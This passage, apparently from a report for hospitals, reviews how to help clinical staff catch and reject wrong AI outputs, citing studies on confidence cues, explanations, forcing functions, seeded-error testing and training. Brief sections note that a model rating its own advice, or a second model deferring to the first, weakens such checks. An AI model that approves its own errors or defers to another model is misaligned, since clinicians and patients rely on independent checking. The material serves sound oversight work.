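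According to the trial's registration by Lahore University of Management Sciences, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 each rated their confidence in the advice, and the average set the colour of the light. The light was red if the average fell below ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy, green if it reached 100%, and orange in between. If the benchmark accuracy were 88% (an invented figure), ratings of 100, 95 and 60 would average 85 and give a red light. If the last rating were 75 instead, the average would be 90 and the light would be orange, even though one of the three ratings was still well below the benchmark.

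Reviewers who didn't know which group each physician was in scored the answers against an expert rubric covering the possible diagnoses, the findings for and against them, the final diagnosis and the next steps. Qazi and colleagues report that the group with the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher on average (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The nudge therefore seems to help, but the size of the gain is uncertain.

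Both groups had AI training, since the registration required at least ten hours of instruction, including practice in evaluating a language model's output. (A 2025 trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, had already tested whether wrong advice harms the performance of such physicians.) The nudge trial therefore measured the gain only in physicians who were already trained. A hospital can't learn from it how the nudge would affect untrained staff, or whether to spend money on the nudge or on the training.

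The setting was also less demanding than a ward. The physicians worked on written vignettes in a supervised session of about 75 minutes, which allowed more than 12 minutes a case, and they had no deteriorating patients to attend to. Half the advice was wrong, far more than staff would see from a tool good enough to buy. Because the treatment group saw both cues together, the trial can't separate the effect of the benchmark figure from that of the traffic light.

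The rating can itself be wrong, and the trial gives little idea how often. All 72 physicians saw the same pre-generated advice, so the trial tested only six pieces of advice and their ratings. Errors planted by researchers may also be easier for a model to detect than errors a model makes. One of the three raters, GPT-5.1, was in effect rating its own advice. If it gave wrong advice about a real patient, it might well rate that advice as correct, and a green light beside wrong advice could leave the doctor worse off than no light.

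### A second model as a check

A hospital can run a second model in the background and alert staff only when it disagrees with the first, instead of rating every output. Like the traffic light, this helps staff recognize when an output may be wrong.

A second model catches fewer errors if it makes the same mistakes as the first, as another set of invented figures illustrates. Suppose 50 of 1,000 outputs are wrong, and the second model objects to 80% of the wrong ones and 5% of the correct ones. Staff then receive 40 justified objections and about 48 unjustified ones. But suppose the models learned from similar data, and the second makes the same mistake as the first in 25 of the 50 wrong outputs. It misses all of those and catches 80% of the other 25, or 20. The remaining 30 errors reach staff without an objection, and staff may take the lack of one as approval.

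The second model can also defer to the first. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026), a pilot audit, presented imaging agents with false findings after they had stated a position. Contrary to the researchers' prediction, the supposed source of a finding made a difference, though they warn that their comparison of sources was not clean. It therefore seems safer for the second model to finish its own analysis before it receives the first model's answer.

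### Explanations

An explanation is meant to help staff recognise errors by showing why the software reached its output. It might be a heatmap over a scan, a list of influential readings, a written argument or a set of citations. In a 2023 *JAMA* study by Jabbour and colleagues, described in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026), 457 clinicians diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure. A biased AI model lowered their accuracy by 9.1 percentage points even when its output came with an explanation, and the explanations did not help them recognise the bias.

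Later work has qualified that result but not overturned it. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a scoping review, found that explanations often increased trust in good systems and reduced it in error-prone ones, but occasionally made clinicians more likely to accept wrong advice. Another review, *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, includes a study in which explanations helped clinicians accept correct advice and reject wrong advice.

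Results with heatmaps have been just as uneven. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI and 87.7% with the AI's prediction. Adding a heatmap raised it to 88.5%, but this further gain was not statistically significant.

AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports a more hopeful result from Filippo Pesapane's group in Milan. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms unaided, then with AI advice, then with AI advice and heatmaps, with at least a month between sessions. Without telling the radiologists, the researchers had shifted 30% of the AI's suspicion ratings by one category. When the radiologists saw a false rating before making their own decision, they followed it in 36.1% of cases without the heatmap and 17.8% with it.

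The two studies may not conflict, because the neurosurgeons' figures measured overall accuracy and the mammography figures measured resistance to planted errors. But only six readers took part. They all saw the heatmaps in the last phase, so practice or growing suspicion could account for some of the improvement.

Citations give a doctor something outside the model to check. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (August 2026), Chanda, Wies and colleagues had 46 dermatology physicians answer 16 questions each. The physicians first answered unaided, then saw a language model's answer with its sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could change their own answer. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as the physicians corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right ones to wrong ones.

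The harm was concentrated in cases where the AI was wrong and the physician had started with the right answer. Physicians who saw no support for the AI's answer in its citations kept their own answer in 23 of 25 of these cases, while those who thought a citation supported the AI kept theirs in only 8 of 23. These numbers are small, and the researchers didn't assign the supportive citations at random, so harder questions could explain some of the gap. The pattern is still worrying because a careful doctor would check the sources, and a passage can support a diagnosis in general but be wrong for the particular patient.

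Showing physicians how an AI reached its output seems mainly to make them less likely to reject correct outputs. *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) compared an agentic model, whose reasoning and tool use physicians could inspect, with a non-agentic version. Physicians distrusted 4.6% of the agentic model's correct outputs, compared with 52.9% of the non-agentic version's. They trusted incorrect outputs at similar rates, 23.9% for the agentic model and 27.4% for the other. This would mean far fewer unnecessary overrides but only slightly fewer missed errors.

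A finding from outside medicine may be the most useful guide to these results. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises five studies with 731 participants, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. A nurse can check whether a probe is loose much faster than she can estimate the patient's risk from scratch. But a pathologist looking at a heatmap still has to decide whether the highlighted cells are cancerous, which is most of the original task.

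The effect of an explanation probably also depends on the user's expertise. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) cites skin-diagnosis experiments in which explanations, including some written by language models, increased automation bias among lay people, while experienced physicians resisted wrong advice better. A new healthcare assistant may therefore accept an explanation that a consultant could find fault with.

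### Asking for the clinician's view first

Designers can also require clinicians to commit to a judgement before they see the AI's. This is a cognitive forcing function, a feature that makes people think before they accept an answer. It helps clinicians check the AI's judgement and recognise when it is wrong, and it may give them a firmer position to defend if they disagree with it.

A visible AI suggestion can be very hard to resist. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside what they believed were AI suggestions. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 45.5% when it was wrong.

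In 2021, Buçinca and colleagues found that forcing functions reduced overreliance more than ordinary explanations did. However, *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that people often found the most effective versions frustrating or cumbersome. Partial explanations, a milder version, reduced reliance on wrong suggestions in *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, but the tasks were finding the shortest path through a network and correcting spelling and grammar.

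Clinical results have been weaker. *AI Watchdog* cites a 373-participant experiment on psychiatric violence risk in which none of three forcing methods reduced bias from AI recommendations. In the Milan study, radiologists who made their own reading first changed a correct rating to match a false one in 33.9% of the altered cases, hardly better than the 36.1% when the AI's rating came first. In the heart-sound experiment, judging first did not protect participants' confidence either.

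Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, randomised 70 physicians to see a language model's opinion before or after forming their own. Physicians scored 85% when the AI went first and 82% when they did, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the AI-first group did significantly better, by 8.9 percentage points. This counts against a rule that the clinician must always go first. But the trial planted no errors in the advice, and the AI was very good at these cases, so a physician who followed it would usually score well. The trial is therefore weaker evidence about what happens when the AI is wrong.

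*Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* found that engaging people's thinking helped them learn, but it questions the common assumption that people over-rely on AI because they don't think enough. A doctor can think hard about a case and still conclude that the AI's judgment is probably better than their own.

Asking the physician for an answer first can also bias the AI's opinion. Everett and colleagues instructed their model to analyse each case before considering the physician's view, but physicians pasted in both together, and the transcripts suggested that the model did not follow this instruction. A physician who suspects pneumonia could then receive an apparently independent second opinion that agrees with her because she mentioned pneumonia. The title of a 2026 paper, *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*,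 describes this risk. The simplest fix is for the software to record the physician's answer but withhold it from the model until the model has given its own.

The deterioration alert doesn't fit this control well, because the alert is often what brings the nurse to the bedside. She can't record a view before it goes off. The screen could instead show that a patient needs assessment and display the risk score only after she has entered her findings.

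### Limiting where the tool runs

A hospital can also prevent the software from being used on cases it handles badly. It might block the deterioration score for children, or for patients on a ward whose monitors don't send data reliably. This stops some wrong outputs from reaching staff, who then don't have to override them. The control works only if the hospital excludes the right cases and its records are accurate. If a clerk enters the wrong ward, the score may appear for a patient who should have been excluded.

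Software can also hold back individual predictions that are likely to mislead. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested this in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), with 259 hospital clinicians who treated simulated patients with acute respiratory failure. The software predicted whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. One group saw every prediction. For the other, the software hid the wrong ones and displayed "the model defers to you". The table shows the clinicians' treatment decisions on the conditions where the software was likely to mislead them.

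| | No AI | All predictions shown | Misleading predictions hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treatment given when not needed | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Treatment withheld when needed | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Hiding the wrong predictions removed the extra overtreatment but not the undertreatment. Clinicians may have taken a missing prediction to mean that the patient didn't have the condition, even though they had confirmed beforehand that it did not mean this. The effect seemed weaker among clinicians who had used decision-support software before, but that comparison was exploratory and the groups differed in other ways.

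The experiment also made the control look more effective than it would be in a hospital. The researchers used the patients' known diagnoses to decide which predictions to hide. Hospital software does not have those diagnoses, so it would hide more correct predictions and show more wrong ones.

Ward staff could mistake a blank risk score for a sign that the patient is at low risk. The display should say that the software hasn't assessed the patient and that normal observations continue. Switching off the whole system also leaves scores blank, but all the work the system was doing must then be done another way.

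### What to test before buying

A vendor's demonstration usually shows a correct output on an uncluttered screen. The hospital needs to see how its nurses and doctors handle wrong outputs on its own computers, with the usual interruptions. It can test this with seeded errors, which are wrong outputs inserted on purpose to see whether staff catch them, as long as the patients are simulated.

The buyer should first find out what the staff would have decided without the software, because a diagnosis that matches a wrong prediction can look like automation bias even when the staff would have made the same error alone. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial with 5,264 AI-assisted readings. The software displayed a wrong prediction 120 times, and the pathologist's final diagnosis matched it 93 times. In 81 of those 93 readings,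 the pathologist had also been wrong without the AI, and in the other 12, a correct diagnosis had become incorrect. A better display might have prevented those 12 errors, but the other 81 cases seem to have been hard.

A test of the deterioration alert might look like this:

| What staff do | What the buyer records |
|---|---|
| Respond to a mixture of true and false alerts | Missed errors and unneeded overrides, counted separately |
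| Assess a patient with a falsely low score | Whether anyone calls for help without an alert |
| Dismiss a false alert, then restore it | Seconds taken, and whether the pager, the score and the doctor's list all change |
| Use one-click dismissal on some cases and a reason box on others | How both kinds of error change |
| Work with a missing score or a misleading green light | Whether they still examine the patient |

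A test with few participants can reveal a bad design but can't show which of two decent designs is better. If 20 nurses each meet three seeded errors and catch 36 of the 60, the catch rate is 60%, with a margin of error of roughly 12 points either way. The real margin is wider because one nurse's three answers tend to be similar. A score of 65% for a rival product in the same test therefore wouldn't show that it is better. The buyer can test the reject button far more thoroughly, since a technician can press it hundreds of times. If it works in all 300 of 300 independent attempts, the true failure rate is probably below 1%.

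Staff who know that a test contains seeded errors will also look for them, and an informative test contains many more errors than a normal week. The results are therefore likely to be better than the hospital will see in practice, especially on night shifts. If nurses miss half the errors even in the test, the buyer should ask for a different display before signing the contract, while the vendor still has a reason to change it.

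## Training staff to recognise and reject wrong outputs

A screen that shows an oxygen reading of 82% helps a nurse only if the nurse knows that a loose probe can cause that reading. People who plan human oversight tend to assume that staff have this knowledge. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) points out that people do not always review AI output effectively or consistently. The usual remedy is a course on what AI can do and where it goes wrong. It is hard to tell whether these courses work, because researchers have tended to train everyone in a study and then test the effect of something else.

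### Twenty hours of training and three wrong answers

The most direct evidence comes from the Lahore group that later tested the confidence nudge. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians in Pakistan first completed a 20-hour course on the capabilities of language models, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. Between 20 June and 15 August 2025, each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could use conventional diagnostic resources and could consult or ignore advice from ChatGPT-4o. For 22 physicians, the advice contained no deliberate errors. The other 22 received advice with errors planted in three of the six cases.

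Three physicians who didn't know which group each answer came from marked the answers, using a rubric that covered the same points as the nudge trial's. The final choice of diagnosis earned at most two points, according to the trial's registration (AEA RCT Registry, *Trust or Verify?*, 2025), so the main score mostly reflects the reasoning around that choice. The researchers reported the accuracy of the final choice separately.

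| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| Top-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

Plain subtraction gives smaller gaps of 11.6 and 14.4 points. The larger figures include the researchers' statistical adjustment, and the conclusion is the same with either set of figures.

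These averages cover all six cases, although only three contained errors. If both groups did equally well on the three sound cases, the whole 14.4-point gap in final diagnoses came from the other three. Physicians who saw the wrong advice would then have been about 62% accurate on those cases, compared with about 90% for physicians who saw good advice. The assumption may be wrong, since a physician who spots one error may start to distrust good advice too. According to NEJM Clinician's summary of the trial, about 70% of physicians in each group consulted ChatGPT. The errors can't have misled those who didn't, so the effect on those who did was presumably larger than the average.

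Every participant had taken the course, so the trial shows that 20 hours of this training did not stop wrong advice from lowering physicians' scores. It doesn't show that the training had no effect. Untrained physicians might have lost 25 points, in which case the course prevented a good deal of harm. They might also have lost only 10, if the course made physicians more comfortable with the tool and so more likely to believe it. An untrained group would have helped to settle this, but the registered plan included only two groups, both trained.

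Training may be able to close only part of the 14-point gap, because the control group had good advice on every case. A physician in the other group who rejected all three wrong answers would still have had to solve those cases without the AI's help, and might well have scored below the control group. Training could reduce errors caused by believing wrong advice, but not those caused by lacking good advice. A group working without AI would have helped to separate the two.

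### Comparing trained with untrained staff

In the same group's earlier trial, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, physicians with access to a language model scored 71.4% and those with only conventional resources scored 42.6%. The adjusted difference was 27.5 points among the 58 who finished. All of them had taken the training, so the trial measured the value of having the model. LUMS, the university that ran the study, presents it as evidence that access alone is not enough and that training is essential. That may be true, but establishing it would require an untrained comparison group.

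Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, also gave physicians written cases with or without a language model, but did not give them a comparable course. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the 50 physicians in that trial scored a median of 76% with the model and 74% without, a difference that was not statistically significant. The gain in the Lahore trial was 27.5 points, but the course may not explain why it was larger. The physicians in Pakistan started from 43%, so they had far more room to improve, and the participants and the time allowed also differed.

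Even if the course did produce the larger gain, it may have done so by making physicians follow the model more closely. In the earlier Lahore trial, the model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who used it, so even a course that taught physicians to defer to the model could have raised scores. The harm from deferring would show up only when the model's advice was wrong. A study of training therefore needs to include planted errors as well as good outputs.

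LUMS also reports that physicians outperformed the model in 31% of cases. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi, who led the research, said these involved red flags and contextual factors that the AI seems to have missed. Such cases would teach staff more than another lecture on how language models work, because a physician's override would have helped the patient.

Other studies of training have measured something easier than error-catching:

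| Study | Who took part | What it compared | Why it leaves the question open |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT and childhood asthma | Doctors | Five minutes of ChatGPT training followed by its use, against training in literature search | The training came together with the tool |
| AI course in clinical reasoning | 139 medical students | Self-rated AI literacy before and after, which rose from 3.57 to 4.23 | Students rated themselves |
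| Short lessons on asking ChatGPT health questions | 592 Australian adults without university education | An animation, images and a comparison group | The outcome was what people intended to do |

The first two papers are *Enhancing pediatric asthma management in underdeveloped regions through ChatGPT training for doctors* and *Integrating Generative AI Into Clinical Reasoning Education for Medical Students*. The last paper, *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically* (Ayre, Taba and colleagues, 2025), did randomise people to different kinds of education. Those who watched an animation were less inclined to ask ChatGPT high-risk questions than those who saw images.

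A study of second-year medical students who had not yet started clinical placements gives particular reason to distrust self-ratings. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026) gave 185 of these students a lecture on AI's capabilities and limits, then a case to work through. The students ranked possible diagnoses, consulted a chatbot and ranked them again. Accuracy improved for 65 and worsened for 26. Both groups rated the AI as more influential than did the students whose accuracy hadn't changed. They seem to have noticed that the chatbot had changed their minds, but couldn't tell whether the change was for the better. Because all the students heard the lecture, its effect can't be determined from this study either.

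An older review of automation research, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concluded that automation bias affects novices and experts alike and "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". The Lahore result fits that conclusion. But training that reduced the bias without preventing it would still be useful to a hospital.

### Clinical experience

There is better evidence that clinicians who know their own field resist wrong outputs more often. In the study by Dratsch and colleagues described earlier, 12 of 40 AI suggestions about mammograms were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that less experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 79.7% when the suggestion was right to 19.8% when it was wrong, a much steeper fall than among very experienced readers, whose accuracy fell to 45.5%. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a study in radiography,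 found a similar pattern with smaller falls. Wrong AI feedback lowered students' accuracy by 9.6% and qualified radiographers' by 4.3%.

*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with 20 radiology residents, found that the odds of automation bias were about a tenth as high at the higher level of training (odds ratio 0.09). With so few residents, the true effect could be a good deal smaller.

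Inexperience seems to make staff more likely both to accept wrong AI advice and to reject correct advice. In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, physicians and students diagnosed ear infections with advice that was right 86% of the time. The students, followed by the least experienced physicians, were most prone to follow the advice when it was wrong. They were also most prone to keep a wrong diagnosis when the advice was right. Making these people more suspicious of the advice would reduce the first mistake but increase the second, so they need enough clinical knowledge to judge whether the advice is right.

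These studies compare people who differ in age and career as well as knowledge, so they don't prove that a month of extra teaching would have the same effect. Still, they suggest that a hospital shouldn't spend its whole training budget on AI. For the deterioration alert, an hour on how patients deteriorate may be more useful than an hour on machine learning. A nurse doesn't need to know what kind of model produced a score to question it. If she knows that beta blockers slow the heart, she will not be reassured by a normal pulse in a patient who takes them and may be bleeding, whatever the score.

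### Letting staff see the system fail

Most courses warn people that AI makes mistakes. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) describe a Berlin experiment that tested whether it helps to let people experience some. Twenty-four engineering students ran a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. The students could check the gauges themselves, but each check took a mouse click and they had other tasks to do.

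The researchers told all the students that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. During training, half the students worked with an aid that handled all ten faults correctly. For the other half, the aid did not flag two of the ten, and the experimenter gave feedback after each unit on which faults the students had detected. Everyone then worked for 100 minutes and met 14 faults. The aid got the first nine right, missed the tenth and thirteenth, and gave a false diagnosis for the last.

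| | Only warned of failures | Experienced missed alarms in training |
|---|---|---|
| Overlooked the first missed alarm | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second missed alarm | 22% | 18% |
| Followed the false diagnosis | About 74% | About 74% |

The warning alone did little to prepare people for the first missed alarm. After that, the two groups behaved almost identically, so the warned group learned from one real failure roughly what the other group had learned in training. It is much better for staff to experience their first failure in a classroom than on a ward, where it affects a patient.

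People seem to learn to distrust only the function they have seen fail, which limits what a hospital can expect from training. Students who had seen an automated aid fail to raise alarms were no better at rejecting its wrong diagnosis. In an earlier experiment from the same laboratory, false diagnoses in training made people check diagnoses more carefully, but did not make them watch more closely when the aid was silent. Bahner and colleagues infer that training must include failures of every main function.

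Students who caught the false diagnosis had checked 89% of the relevant readings during the earlier faults, compared with 49% among those who followed it. But checking wasn't always enough. A fifth of those who followed it had looked at everything they needed to prove it wrong, and still either didn't recognise the error or didn't trust their own interpretation of the evidence.

This was a small experiment with students, who were tested in the same session as the training, so it can't show whether the effect lasts for months. Still, the training is a cheap improvement on a slide that says "AI can make mistakes". In a simulated shift, the alert should sometimes go off for a patient with a loose probe and sometimes stay silent while a patient gets worse. If nurses practise only on false alerts, the Berlin results suggest they may become quicker to dismiss alerts and no better at noticing a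 falsely low score.

*Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a review of AI for sepsis, which deterioration alerts often pick up, recommends simulation with intentionally wrong AI advice for the same purpose. It also recommends a "diagnostic time-out", a deliberate pause when the output conflicts with what the clinician finds at the bedside. In the same session, a nurse could practise this with a low-risk score for a patient who is grey and sweating. She would have to stop and say aloud whether she trusts the score or what she sees, and why.

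### What each role needs to learn

A nurse, a doctor, a buyer and a clinical safety lead need different courses. Health Education England, then responsible for training the NHS workforce, and the NHS AI Lab described five roles people take on in relation to AI, which they called "archetypes". Shapers set national policy and regulation. Drivers lead local strategy and decide what to buy. Creators develop the tools. Embedders install, check and monitor the tools, and teach colleagues to use them. Users work with the tools in daily care. In the hypothetical hospital, the nurse and doctor are Users, the buyer is a Driver and the clinical safety lead is an Embedder.

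In *How should we train clinicians for artificial intelligence in healthcare?*, Misra, Keane and Hogg (2024) turned this work into three levels of training. All clinicians would get a few hours on the basics, including that current clinical AI products generally don't keep learning from patients. Most would also be trained in the specific products they use, covering which patients a product doesn't suit and how its errors show up in the work. A few would become clinical champions, with deep knowledge of their own specialty and enough technical knowledge to oversee a tool from purchase to retirement.

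For the deterioration alert, a curriculum might look like this, with invented details about the product:

| | Bedside nurse | Doctor | Buyer | Clinical safety lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the tool | It estimates risk over the next few hours and doesn't diagnose | What the score leaves out, such as pain or the patient's care plan | The vendor's intended use, and whether the wards' plans fit it | Whether staff have started using it for anything else |
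| Known failures | Loose probes, late charting, falsely low scores | Drugs and conditions that hide the usual signs | Rates of false alerts and missed cases in hospitals elsewhere | Local failures, and new ones after an update |
| Patients it was not tested on | A short list, such as pregnant patients and under-18s | How to assess those patients without a score | How the vendor's test patients differ from the hospital's | Which patients to exclude, and whether the exclusion works |
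| How to reject it | Dismiss, restore and mark a faulty reading | The same, and how to record a disagreement | Which reject and stop functions the contract must guarantee | How to restrict or suspend the alert, and who may order it |
| Whom to call | The junior doctor, then the consultant | The consultant, and the safety lead about repeated errors | The vendor and the safety lead, before signing | The clinical lead, the digital team and the vendor |

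The material in the nurse's column should fit into a session of an hour or two, mostly spent on simulated cases. Giving 300 nurses a 20-hour general course like the one the Lahore physicians received would take 6,000 hours, the working year of three or four full-time nurses. That is hard to justify for a course that might not make staff any better at catching errors.

Doctors who also use a language model need to know how it can fail in ways that the alert doesn't. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, a framework paper, describes an experiment by Omar and colleagues, who wrote 300 clinical cases that each contained one false detail, such as an invented laboratory value. Six language models elaborated on the false detail in 50% to 82% of their outputs, depending on the model and the prompt. Better prompts lowered the average from 66% to 44%, so it makes sense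 to teach doctors to write them, but many outputs still contained the error. Because the false detail was in the text given to the model, doctors should practise rechecking their own notes as well as the model's answer.

Health Education England treats knowledge of cognitive biases as an advanced need for Creators, Embedders and Users, but not for Drivers. This is questionable for Drivers who buy systems, because they may decide whether nurses can dismiss an alert with one click or must type a reason. Teams can meet the framework's requirements collectively, so a hospital could fill the gap by adding a safety lead or an experienced nurse to the purchasing team. The framework also includes useful questions for buyers, such as whether the system can detect unusual cases and whether the training data suit the local population.

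Misra and colleagues would make vendors responsible for the initial product training, with input from the hospital, but warn that relying on vendors may leave local risks uncovered. A vendor's trainer knows the software well but probably doesn't know, for example, that the monitors on one ward lose their connection every afternoon. The safety lead should add such local failures to the course. A suitable safety lead may be hard to find, because the people interviewed for the NHS work described Embedders as one of the rarest archetypes in the workforce. Training has to start early for champions, who typically begin work at least two years before a tool goes live, according to Misra and colleagues. A nurse's session is best held shortly before she first uses the alert.

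### Teaching on the job

Much of a junior doctor's training happens in short conversations with a senior colleague about a patient. Abdulnour, Gin and Boscardin (2025), in *Educational Strategies for Clinical Supervision of Artificial Intelligence Use*, argue that supervisors should use these conversations to teach critical thinking about AI. They cite a study in which more than a third of advanced medical students missed wrong answers from a language model. They also worry about "never-skilling", in which trainees who rely on AI from the start never develop a skill, and "mis-skilling", in which the AI's errors reinforce bad habits.

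Their method, DEFT-AI, stands for diagnosis, evidence, feedback, teaching and AI recommendation. UCSF's *Diagnosis, Evidence, Feedback and Teaching (DEFT) AI* presents it as a way to supervise a learner's thinking and use of AI together. Ochsner's *Teaching Medicine in the Age of AI* sets out the steps for teachers. Suppose, for example, that a junior doctor has asked a language model about a man who is breathing fast two days after bowel surgery, and tells the consultant that the patient is in pain.

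The consultant first asks the junior doctor what she herself thought was wrong with the patient, and what she typed into the model. This separates her reasoning from the software's, and may show that she told the model about the pain but left out a swollen calf. The consultant then asks for the evidence for and against pain as the cause of the fast breathing, and whether she opened the sources the model cited. Next, she has to say where her view differed from the model's and which was right. The consultant teaches the clinical point, that a blood clot in the lung can also make a patient breathe fast after surgery, and explains that her mistake in using the AI was to ask an incomplete question. Finally, they agree how she should use the model next time.

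The conversation takes a few minutes and needs no new software. Its main advantage is that it teaches doctors the clinical knowledge that recognising errors seems to depend on, when they need it. It also makes the use of AI visible. According to Ochsner's slides, residents whose seniors never demonstrate AI use will use it badly and in private. A trial with planted errors could test whether doctors taught this way catch more of them. The method relies on supervisors who can spot the error themselves. *Educational strategies for supervision of AI use*, a summary of the same article, notes that combining human and AI reasoning improves performance when clinicians already have strong skills.

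### A competency test with 20 cases

Attending a training session is little evidence that a nurse can catch a wrong output, so the hospital has to test her. According to the health literacy framework, assessing staff before deployment is not standard practice. The hypothetical hospital could use 20 simulated cases, each taking about three minutes. Six would contain seeded errors and the other 14 would show correct outputs.

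| Output | Cases | Example | Right response |
|---|---|---|---|
| True alert | 7 | Fast breathing and new confusion | Call the doctor or the team |
| Correct low score | 7 | Stable readings after a hip operation | Continue routine observations |
| False alert (seeded) | 3 | A loose probe, or another patient's blood result | Dismiss the alert and mark the reading |
| Falsely low score (seeded) | 3 | A bleeding patient whose medicine keeps the pulse slow | Call for help without an alert |

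The test includes both kinds of seeded error because the Berlin students learned to distrust only the function they had seen fail. The first five cases should all be correct so that the nurse comes to trust the system. Dratsch and colleagues did much the same with their first ten mammograms. If staff know to expect six errors, they will stop looking after the sixth, so other versions of the test should contain slightly more or fewer.

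The hospital scores missed errors and unneeded overrides separately. To pass, a nurse must catch at least five of the six errors and reject no more than two of the 14 correct outputs. Here are four invented results:

| | Errors caught (of 6) | Correct outputs rejected (of 14) | Total right (of 20) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amina | 5 | 1 | 18 | Pass |
| Ben | 2 | 0 | 16 | Retrain on missed errors |
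| Carla | 6 | 5 | 15 | Retrain on unneeded overrides |
| Someone who accepts everything | 0 | 0 | 14 | Retrain on missed errors |

A single overall mark would hide missed errors. Ben got 80% of the cases right, which would pass many ordinary exams, but he missed four of the six errors. A nurse who never overrides anything would still get 70%. A nurse who rejects every output would catch all six errors but fail on the correct outputs, having rejected those too. A nurse who tossed a coin for each case would pass less than once in 1,000 attempts.

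Retraining should match the mistake. If Ben missed all three falsely low scores, he needs practice with patients who are getting worse while the system gives no alert. Carla needs to see more true alerts, including some with untidy readings. The hospital may want to be stricter about true alerts than the pass mark requires, because dismissing one is the more dangerous mistake. Until a nurse passes, a colleague who has passed can confirm their dismissals.

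A 20-case test with six errors is too short to measure one person's skill precisely. Suppose a good nurse catches 90% of errors in the long run, a weaker one catches 60%, and both reject 5% of correct outputs. The good nurse would pass about 86% of the time and the weaker one about 23%. Doubling the test to 40 cases, with 12 errors and the same proportions required to pass, changes those figures to about 88% and 8%, but takes two hours instead of one. A reasonable compromise is to give everyone the short test and give people who fail the long one, with new cases so that they can't rely on memory.

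The results can also reveal faults in the product or the test. If half the nurses on a ward miss the same seeded error, the screen may hide the reading they needed or the case may be unfair, and more lessons probably won't help.

Like the buyer's test, this one has an unrealistic mix of cases, with three false alerts in ten, compared with eight in ten on the ward. A nurse who passes has shown that she can recognise these errors when she has three minutes for each patient. She may not have that long at 4 a.m., and she may not feel free to act on the errors she recognises.

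### Testing again after a software update

A software update can make staff training out of date. Suppose nurses have learned that a sudden drop in the oxygen reading usually means a loose probe, and the vendor then releases a version that filters out most of these false readings. An alert based on a sudden drop is now much more likely to be real, but an experienced nurse may keep dismissing it as she was trained to, which increases her unneeded overrides. The new filter may also hide a few genuine drops, and staff have not practised catching that kind of error.

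The hospital therefore needs a rule for which updates require retesting staff. A sensible trigger is any change to the model, its alert threshold, the data it uses, the patients it covers or the screen staff see. A security patch that changes none of these can go ahead without a retest. The safety lead rewrites the seeded cases to include the new version's known failures, since the old cases would only show that staff remember the old version. Health Education England already makes Embedders responsible for continuously updating product-specific education.

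If the alert is updated monthly, testing all 300 nurses for an hour after each update would take 3,600 hours a year, roughly the work of two full-time nurses. The hospital could instead ask 20 nurses from different wards to take the full test on each new version before it goes live. Everyone else would get a short briefing and two or three practice cases on what has changed. If several of the 20 failed on errors they used to catch, the hospital would delay the update and retrain all staff who use the alert.

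This works only if the vendor gives notice, so the contract should require a plain description of each change several weeks ahead. If an update arrives without a description, the safety lead can't write the new cases, and the hospital should keep running the old version until she can.

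## Workload, hierarchy and pressure to comply

A nurse can pass the competency test, have a working dismiss button and still follow an alert she knows is wrong, because she has five other patients waiting or a senior colleague has told her to get on with it. In the invented example used earlier, ward staff overrode about 36% of the AI's wrong outputs. Suppose that at night the same staff, using the same software, can check only 60% of those outputs instead of 90%, and act on 40% of the errors they notice instead of 70%. They would then override about 14% (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.95).

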